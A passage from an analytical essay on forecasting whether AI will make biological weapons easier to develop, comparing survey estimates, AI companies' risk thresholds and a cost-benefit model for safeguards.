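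The Delphi study's financial threshold probably tilts the answers towards cyberattacks, because $100 billion in damage is much easier to reach than a million deaths. The researchers raised the threshold from $10 billion because some AI risks already cause more damage than that every year. The study's two thresholds equate one death with $100,000. The figure is $10 million in the institute's 2026 survey, which counts $1 trillion the same as 100,000 deaths, and roughly $8 million for Righetti, who equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion. At Righetti's value, a million deaths would equal about $8 trillion, or eighty times the Delphi study's financial threshold.

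The LEAP question about a major harm event has the opposite imbalance. It equates 50 deaths with $100 billion, or $2 billion per death, so one bad transport accident caused by AI could qualify. This low threshold for deaths is one reason the answers are as high as 62% and 70%. Respondents most often expected the event to come from a cyberattack or AI errors in critical infrastructure, and less often from deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

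Axios also reported a figure of 12% for AI's "dangerous capabilities". The two figures overlap, so they can't be added together. Saeri and colleagues write that AI help with a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both categories.

Other results also call for caution. The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with mitigations. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because the outcomes are probably correlated and they did not ask the experts for a combined probability. The experts also gave environmental harm from AI, such as the energy use of data centres, the same 12% as weapons and cyberattacks. If that seems implausible, it is a reason to doubt the weapons figure too, because both come from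 the same scale.

The study also reports averages instead of medians, so a panel in which eight experts said 5% and two said 85% would produce the same 21%. The 84 people who rated weapons and cyberattacks had listed this as an area of expertise, and people often specialise in what worries them. They qualified for the panel through work on AI risk, so they did not need to know any biology. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

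### Matching the events

Even the estimates that concern only biology need adjusting before anyone can compare them, and some of the adjustments are guesswork.

Righetti counts only deliberate attacks, while the institute's surveys also include laboratory accidents. Taking accidents out of the 0.3% would require knowing their share, which the institute did not ask about. According to Williams, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected 0.68 laboratory escapes and two biological attacks with more than 1,000 deaths each by 2050, while the experts expected 0.5 escapes and 3.4 attacks. These forecasts suggest that accidents would be between an eighth and a quarter of the total. Their share could well be larger among epidemics that kill 100,000 people, because many biological weapons do not spread from person to person, whereas a virus that escapes from a laboratory may.

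Adjusting an estimate to a different death threshold is harder. The superforecasters in the tournament gave engineered pathogens a 4% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity and a 0.8% chance of killing at least 10%, so a tenfold higher threshold made the event five times less likely. If the same ratio held between 100,000 and a million deaths, the institute's 0.3% would become 0.06%. But in Righetti's model a typical epidemic kills 2.5 million people, so raising the threshold from 10,000 deaths to a million would exclude fewer than half of the epidemics. Whether the adjustment is a factor of two or five depends on how outbreaks grow, and the forecasters have very little evidence about that.

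The estimates also differ in whether AI must be involved. The institute's surveys count an epidemic even if the person who started it had never used AI, while the Delphi study counts only harm that involves AI. The LEAP survey covered both. Assuming rapid AI progress, the experts' median probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 is 15% from any cause and 10% from causes related to AI. Neither figure is specific to biology. Respondents who attributed most of the danger to AI argued that it is becoming part of every path to catastrophe. If so, almost any catastrophe will eventually count as AI-related.

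LEAP's catastrophe figures are also conditional on how fast AI progresses. The choice of scenario matters most in the short term. By 2030, the median is 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress, a twelvefold difference. To get a single figure, a reader has to decide how likely each scenario is, and LEAP's published estimate of those likelihoods is unreliable. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the survey asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 to describe AI's progress, but the published text presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. A panellist who was certain that a quarter of her colleagues would choose "rapid" should have answered 25%, even if she thought they would all be mistaken.

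### From one year to ten

The ten-year figures given earlier, about 3% and 14%, come from the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, where *p* is an annual risk that stays constant. When the risk changes during the decade, a forecaster multiplies the separate chances of getting through each year without an event. Suppose the risk is 0.3% for three years and rises to 1.5% in the fourth. The total is then

1 − 0.997³ × 0.985⁷ ≈ 10.8%.

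| Annual risk | Chance of at least one epidemic in ten years |
|---|---|
| 0.3% throughout | 3.0% |
| 1.5% throughout | 14.0% |
| 0.3% for three years, then 1.5% | 10.8% |
| 1.25% throughout | 11.8% |
| 1.25% for three years, then 0.4% | 6.4% |

AI has already matched the top virologists on the test, so a reader who trusts the experts' conditional forecast would use 1.5% for every year of the decade. The delayed rise is for readers who think attackers will need a few years to benefit from such models. The last two rows use the experts' estimates for a world in which AI enables half of non-experts to do a difficult laboratory task. In the final row, companies and governments introduce both sets of safeguards in year four. The safeguards nearly halve the ten-year risk, but more than half of the remaining risk comes from the three years before they are introduced.

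This calculation extends the survey results beyond 2028, the only year the Forecasting Research Institute asked about. The experts never said that the risk would be the same in 2035. Models will probably be much stronger by then, but vaccines, screening and surveillance may be too. The calculation also treats the years as independent, but a deliberate epidemic in 2029 might lead governments to restrict AI and laboratory supplies, or it might inspire imitators.

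Uncertainty about the annual risk matters too, though less. Suppose a forecaster thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2.9%, which averages 1.5%. The corresponding ten-year risks are 1.0% and 25.5%, which average 13.2%, while a constant annual risk of 1.5% gives 14.0%. The average is lower because a higher annual risk makes several epidemics in a decade more likely, and the formula counts a decade with several epidemics the same as a decade with one.

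The formula can also convert a multi-year probability into an annual one. The Delphi study's 21% chance over five years under business as usual corresponds to 4.6% a year, and its 12% with mitigations corresponds to 2.5% a year. Both are higher than any of the annual figures for biology in the table, as one would expect from a question that includes cyberattacks and financial losses. The comparison therefore gives no reason to think the estimates in the survey of biologists were too low.

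### Where experts and superforecasters part

In the 2022 tournament, the gap between experts and superforecasters on engineered pathogens grew with the size of the disaster:

| Engineered pathogen, by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills more than 1% of humanity | 10.25% | 4% | 2.6 |
| Kills at least 10% | 3% | 0.8% | 3.8 |
| Leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |

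Dividing each row by the row above it gives the chance that a pathogen that killed the smaller share of people would go on to kill the larger share. The experts' figures imply a one-in-three chance that an engineered pathogen that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill nearly everybody, while the superforecasters' figures imply one in eighty. The groups differed much less over whether a pathogen that killed 1% would reach 10%, at 29% and 20%. Most of the hundredfold gap between them therefore concerns whether people could survive an extreme pandemic, through isolation or treatment, rather than whether somebody could make the pathogen.

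These ratios are rough because only seven specialists in biological risk answered the last survey, and the medians in different rows may come from different people. Older published estimates vary just as widely. Williams compares estimates of the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe from biological causes, which range from 0.01% in a 2015 report to Ord's 3.3%.

The superforecasters were sometimes more worried than the experts. They expected a total of about 0.19 biological attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050, most of them by states, while the experts' median was zero for both states and other attackers. Oddly, the experts still gave a 3% chance of something 8,000 times worse by 2100. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates to their estimates for particular causes, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing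 a pathogen itself. The later deadline may also explain part of the difference. In the LEAP survey, too, the superforecasters were more confident than the experts that AI would cause a major harm event by 2050.

The tournament's teams wrote down their reasons on the less sensitive questions, though Williams does not separate the experts' arguments from the superforecasters'. Those who gave higher probabilities argued that technology will let more people make dangerous pathogens, and that making one is easier than defending against it. They also argued that a country without nuclear weapons might want a biological deterrent, and that a few individuals might want to kill everyone. Some thought that future weapons might not harm the attacker's own side, for example if it had been immunised first, which would remove one of the main reasons not to use them.

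Participants with lower estimates doubted that anyone could easily make a pathogen that was both deadly and contagious enough, or that anyone would prefer one to a weapon that can be aimed. One wrote that they were "struggling to see the incentive for a state" to use biological weapons on a mass scale.

The participants also disagreed about how to use the historical record. Most counted only confirmed attacks, so they started from zero on most of the questions about biological weapons. Others wanted to include suspected or attempted attacks, or even cases where an attacker would have used such a weapon if he could have got one. Natural pandemics had a longer record, and several teams calculated that it implied a 20–24% chance of one killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100. Both groups' median forecasts were much lower, at 8% for the experts and under 4% for the superforecasters, mainly because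 participants expected modern medicine to reduce the risk.

It is unclear which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters have mostly proved accurate on questions that resolve within a year or so, and nobody has shown that their skill extends to forecasts for 2100. Experts know more about the science, but many may have joined the panel because they were worried. The two recent tests do not settle the question, because superforecasters came closest on the laboratory trial but both groups were off by years on the virology test. Jackson and colleagues note that because the groups diverge, researchers lack a firm human baseline for checking AI forecasters.

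Discussion alone seems unlikely to close such a gap, so the Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out what evidence would. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about AI in general worked together to look for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The worried group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. A similar exercise on biology could use the next laboratory trials, because both groups could say in advance how much each result would change their estimates.

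The gap between the two groups matters less for the next ten years than the tournament suggests. The institute's 2025 survey asked about 100,000 deaths in one year instead of extinction within a lifetime, and the two groups' estimates were relatively close.

### Whether weapons become easier to develop

Almost every figure in the table concerns a consequence, so a low forecast does not rule out that AI will make development much easier.

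Nor can anyone work backwards from an epidemic forecast to the missing probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that a lone attacker or very small group will start an epidemic in the next ten years. On Righetti's figures, that risk is about 1.5% over a decade without AI help and 10.0% with it, so 4% would imply a 29% chance that AI provides the help:

0.29 × 10.0% + 0.71 × 1.5% ≈ 4%.

But another forecaster could give the same 4% because she puts the annual risk at 0.4% regardless of AI. She may see no chance that AI will make weapons much easier to develop, while the first forecaster thinks the chance is substantial.

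Only the forecasts about capabilities and about what novices can do bear on development. In the 2025 survey, most experts expected the listed capabilities between 2030 and 2040. These dates imply rough probabilities. An expert whose median date is 2034 thinks the capability is as likely as not to arrive by then, and so has at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2036. A median of 2039 implies at most a 50% chance by 2036. The experts' dates fall on both sides of 2036, which suggests that in early 2025 they saw the odds for a typical capability on the list as not far from even.

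That figure should be adjusted for what has happened since. AI reached the virology capability by April 2025, which is a reason to move the other dates earlier. But high scores on a written test are the easiest item on such a list to achieve. The assumption closest to "much easier to develop" was that AI enables 10% or 50% of non-experts to do the laboratory work. The trial with beginners found no sign that mid-2025 models could do this.

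The forecasts in the 2026 survey suggest slower progress. The median forecast was that 11% of beginners with AI would succeed in a 2030 repeat of the trial, and three-quarters of respondents said 15% or less. AI would have to raise the success rate to about 20% to triple what beginners achieved with the internet alone. By that measure, most respondents did not expect AI to make the work much easier for beginners by 2030. The survey did not cover 2036, and NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, which draws on 21 experts consulted in late 2025, covers only a three-year period.

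The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. An attacker could take much longer than the trial's eight weeks, and most of the 2026 respondents thought that success in the trial's tasks would correlate with success at making a virus over several months. A forecaster could reasonably expect only one beginner in nine to finish within eight weeks in 2030 and still expect AI to help many more people who continue for a year.

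## When a number helps a decision and when it misleads

Every few months, AI companies have to decide whether a new model needs stronger protection against biological misuse, and they cannot wait for forecasters to agree. Their thresholds use terms such as "significantly" and "meaningful" instead of numbers.

### The companies' thresholds

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's wording for biological threats. Google DeepMind also tracks biological risk. Its wording for cyberattacks, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, shows a different approach.

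| Threshold | Deciding words | Who gets the help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | "Significantly help" | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Not stated |
| Anthropic, new weapons | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts | A well-funded team | A world with only the AI of 2023 |
| OpenAI, biological threats | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Novices | What they could do without the model |
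| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | "Sufficient uplift" for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Not stated | A world without generative AI |

Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is the most specific. The weapon must be able to cause harm at least as bad as COVID-19, and the experts the model replaces must be rare, perhaps numbering in the hundreds. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a calculation because it refers to expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by its size. But none of the four thresholds includes a figure for how much help is too much.

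The thresholds also measure different things. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI sets its cyberattack thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind sets its by the harm that would follow, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment.

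### From "we cannot rule it out" to safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. It had not established that the model could significantly help a novice, but it could not rule this out as it had for the earlier models.

Anthropic was still unsure sixteen months later, when it applied its safeguards for known weapons to Mythos 5.1 as a precaution. These safeguards include software that checks requests and answers in real time, exemptions for approved users, rewards for people who find ways round the protections, and security against theft of the model. With them in place, Anthropic considers the remaining risk "low, but still not negligible". It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons, but still restricted access to some advanced biology.

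In November Anthropic released its next model in two forms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable because it has biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial research in those fields can apply for Mythos, which is less restricted.

Outside reviewers have tried to work out how Anthropic reaches these verdicts. MCNAIR found that the decision about Mythos 5.1 and new weapons rested mostly on exercises in which people judged the model's strategy, ideas and technical advice too weak. Mowshowitz describes the method less formally ("A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe") and adds that it usually leads to good decisions.

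In February, Anthropic (2026) promised regular reports that would "quantify risk" across its released models. The headings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still use words rather than numbers, rating some possibilities "very unlikely" and others "somewhat unlikely". These ratings concern a different danger, that of AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend.

### What counts as ruling something out

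Taken literally, "we cannot rule it out" fits any probability above zero. By that standard, every model would need the safeguards, because nobody can prove that a chatbot will never help anyone make a weapon. But Anthropic did rule out the danger for its earlier models, so it must have had some cut-off in mind, even if nobody wrote it down.

Statisticians often treat an effect as ruled out when it lies outside a 95% confidence interval. By that convention, the 2025 laboratory trial, which recorded nine successes, ruled out a gain of ten percentage points in beginners' success rate, but not a doubling of it. A company could therefore have cited the trial as grounds for releasing a model without extra safeguards if it took "significantly help" to mean a ten-point gain, but not if it took the phrase to mean a doubling.

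Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They therefore want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold gain. Researchers in many fields settle for 80%. They also want researchers to set a limit beforehand and, if a trial finds no significant difference, to show that any effect is smaller than that limit, because such a result may only mean that the trial was too small.

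### The probability inside a decision

Whether to add a safeguard depends on its cost as well as on the danger. It is worth having if

*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the model gives dangerous help, *s* is the share of the resulting harm that the safeguard prevents, *H* is the harm that the help would add in a year, and *C* is the yearly cost of the safeguard. The break-even probability is therefore *C* ÷ (*s* × *H*).

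Righetti's estimates can supply *H*. The scenario with AI help adds 12,000 expected deaths a year to the baseline, a harm valued at about $100 billion. Suppose a safeguard prevents half of this harm and costs $1 billion a year. The table uses the low end, middle and high end of Righetti's range for the harm.

| Added harm in a year | Yearly benefit if *p* is 10% | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | 20% |
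| $100 billion | $5 billion | 2% |
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | 0.2% |

On the middle estimate, the safeguard is worthwhile even if the chance that the model gives this much help is only 2%. If the chance is above 20%, the safeguard is worthwhile on all three estimates, and if it is below 0.2%, on none of them. Between those figures, the decision depends on how large the harm would be.

The answer also depends on whose estimates one uses. The median estimates of all eleven of Righetti's reviewers rise from 2,000 to 8,000 expected deaths a year, which gives a break-even probability of 4% at the same value per death. The six subject experts' medians rise only from 5,000 to 7,000, which gives 12%. Averages would be higher than these medians, so the true break-even points are probably lower.

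A more drastic measure needs a higher probability to justify it. Suppose keeping a model off the market would prevent all the harm but cost society $20 billion a year in lost benefits. On the middle estimate, the break-even probability would be 20%. "We cannot rule it out" may therefore be a sensible test for a cheap safeguard, but it is a poor one for a ban. A company that uses the phrase for both decisions obscures how much more likely the harm must be to justify a ban.

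Safeguards burden some people with innocent questions. When Fable 5 received a biology question that looked risky, the system switched to a less capable model, sometimes when people were asking about symptoms or laboratory results. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. If such switches accounted for the whole $1 billion cost in the example, and the new version still stopped as many attackers, the cost would fall to $150 million and the break-even probability would fall from 2% to 0.3%. Making a safeguard more accurate can therefore justify using it against a less likely danger.

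The safeguard's benefit also depends on other companies. If half of the attackers it blocks could switch to a rival's equally capable model, it would prevent a quarter of the harm instead of half, and the break-even probability would double to 4%. Anthropic gave this kind of dependence as its reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. It had previously committed to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did.

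Anthropic's new policy recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promises to promote this standard but does not commit to meeting it alone. It does commit to keeping at least its present biological safeguards. The standard would be hard to apply without a way to measure "significantly". For example, in Righetti's scenario an epidemic becomes seven times as likely, but the annual risk rises by less than one percentage point.

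### Comparisons with other dangers

Officials can also use an estimate of expected harm to compare biological attacks with dangers they already manage. Righetti concludes that the scenario with AI help would count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's framework, which defines the term as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

This comparison depends on what OpenAI's definition counts. The 12,000 deaths are an annual average over many years with no epidemic and a rare year with perhaps millions of deaths. If the definition refers to a single event, any epidemic in Righetti's model meets it, with or without AI. If it refers to expected deaths in a year, Righetti's baseline of 2,000 arguably meets it too. The definition distinguishes the AI scenario from the baseline only if it counts just the harm that AI adds, and even then the $100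 billion is somewhat below "hundreds of billions".

New laws set a much lower bar for calling a risk "catastrophic". Anterola and colleagues cite California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition specifies a size of harm but no probability. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, uses "catastrophic" for existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and explicitly does not adopt any legal definition.

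The British government's National Risk Register helps officials compare very different emergencies by rating each for likelihood and impact. Righetti places the lone-attacker epidemic on a simplified version of its grid, where AI help moves the risk into a more worrying category. To use this result, an official would have to convert a worldwide estimate into a British one. A single point on the grid also does not show how wide Righetti's interval is.

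Still, the comparison helps show how large a response the risk warrants. Righetti argues that tens of thousands of expected deaths a year would justify action, but that governments should weigh them against natural pandemics and other threats to health. The report likens targeted safeguards to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars. That argument would be hard to make if we knew only that AI "could" help a terrorist.

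### The case against numbers

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no tested theory, so a probability is little more than a feeling expressed as a number.

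The objection is weaker for biological weapons than for extinction, because data support some parts of the estimate. But the data hardly help in estimating how many people would try to start an epidemic, and on that question the objection is just as strong. Righetti cites the same essay for a more modest recommendation, that forecasters should explain clearly how they reached their figures.

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that any decision implies a probability. A government that refuses the $1 billion safeguard in the example is acting as if the chance of dangerous help were below 2%, or as if the harm were smaller than Righetti thinks. Calling the danger "speculative" still implies this judgement but makes it harder to challenge. However, the reply shows only that a choice is consistent with some range of probabilities, not that anybody knows where in that range the true probability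 is. An official may also reasonably prefer a measure that works fairly well across the whole range, such as better surveillance for outbreaks of any origin, to one that is best only if a particular estimate is right.

Righetti cites the biodefence scholar Koblentz, who wrote in 2011 that cognitive biases can distort forecasts of terrorist attacks with biological and similar weapons. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, noted that past cases are little help in checking predictions of such rare events. Models do not necessarily solve these problems. The political scientists Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached vastly different conclusions.

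But the same biases affect people who express their forecasts in words. A writer who finds a scenario vivid may call it a "serious threat", and readers cannot tell how much the vividness raised the writer's estimate. Righetti quotes a source that calls predictions in much of the terrorism literature "rather vague and imprecise". Bunn and Mueller at least published models that others could compare factor by factor. The risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn recommend a "semi-quantitative" approach, in which analysts give numbers along with a written account of what the numbers leave out.

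A third objection is that the evidence is too thin. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed four early studies of whether chatbots helped people plan attacks. One did not compare chatbots with the internet. RAND's study, with 45 participants, and OpenAI's, with 100, found no statistically significant benefit. Anthropic reported a minor benefit but did not say how many people took part. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, was involved in three of the four studies. None tested whether better information led to success at later stages.

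Researchers have since run the laboratory trial and many other tests, but the objection is still persuasive. In 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to turn the companies' vague thresholds into numerical minimum standards. They produced an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks, but found the biological evidence too weak to support a number that every company should have to follow.

But thin evidence calls for a wide range and doesn't support a confident conclusion in either direction. The 2024 review concluded that the AI systems of the time did "not pose an immediate risk". That is also a judgement about probability, and it rested on the same few studies.

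Numbers are most harmful when someone turns an uncertain estimate into a strict limit. Suppose a regulator banned any model that raised the annual risk of an epidemic above 1%. The model would be banned under Righetti's estimate of 1.05% but allowed under the reviewers' 0.6%, although their ranges overlap almost completely. A company estimating its own model's risk could also choose assumptions that keep it under the limit. With Righetti's best guesses, for example, it would only have to drop the assumption that AI encourages more people to try. A regulator would do better to require companies to publish each input and the reasons for it, and to check whether the decision changes under other plausible values.

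### How to be precise and unsure

People often round a number or replace it with a word to signal that they are guessing. Lewis argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that this loses information without telling the reader how unsure the speaker is. "Roughly 10%" might mean anything from 9% to 11%, or from 2% to 40%. Rounding also causes errors in later calculations. For example, rounding 12% to 10% makes every product that uses it a sixth too low.

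Lewis recommends giving a best estimate along with its resilience, meaning how much the speaker expects it to change after more thought or evidence. The chance that a fair coin lands heads is a resilient 50%, because further study will hardly change it. Someone guessing whether it is morning in a town she has never heard of might also say 50%, but a few seconds on the internet would move her estimate close to 0% or 100%.

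The difference matters when an estimate is close to a break-even point. Suppose two advisers both put the chance of dangerous help at 3%, and the safeguard is worthwhile above 2%. One has studied the question for months and expects to stay near 3%, so the company may as well adopt the safeguard now. The other has made a quick guess and thinks a week's work would probably lower her estimate to 1%, but has a one-in-four chance of raising it to 9%. If the company can wait a week with little expense or risk, it should ask her to do the work first.

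Her expectations are consistent because her possible future estimates average out to the present one:

0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 9% = 3%.

If she expected the evidence to raise her estimate on average, she should raise it now.

A speaker can give an ordinary 90% interval for a measurable quantity, such as the share of beginners who will complete a task. An interval around the probability of a single event is harder to interpret, because the outcome will not reveal what the correct forecast was. Lewis proposes predicting what a better-informed person would say, such as the median superforecaster or the speaker herself after five more hours of work. Anyone can later check such a prediction by doing the extra work or asking the superforecasters.

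A forecast that might affect billions of dollars and many lives deserves a few sentences rather than a bare percentage, though Lewis accepts that this would be absurd for telling someone when you will be back from the shops. The forecast should define the event, give the probability and the main evidence on each side, and explain how far the estimate might move. The following statement does this for whether AI will make biological weapons much easier to develop. Its 70% is one defensible reading of the evidence, and a more sceptical forecaster could use the same form to defend 40%.

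I think there is about a 70% chance that, by the end of 2036, AI will make biological weapons much easier for beginners to develop. By "much easier" I mean that science graduates without laboratory training would be at least three times as likely to complete the difficult laboratory work within six months with the best AI, its safeguards switched off, as with the internet alone. A large randomised trial using harmless tasks could settle this. I am 90% sure that a well-informed panel with a month to study the question would give a probability between 45% and 90%. My estimate is above 50% because AI already outscores virologists on written troubleshooting questions, and because the 2026 models avoid some of the mistakes that held beginners back in 2025. It is well below 100% because the 2025 trial found no clear benefit, and most forecasters surveyed since then expect beginners to improve only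 slowly up to 2030. The evidence most likely to change my mind is a large trial of the best models of 2027. I give it a 25% chance of finding a threefold benefit, which would raise my estimate to about 95%. Any other result would lower it to about 62%. The 70% is not the chance of an attack. I put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths between 0.1% and 2% a year, and I am much less sure of that range because it depends on how many people would want to start one.
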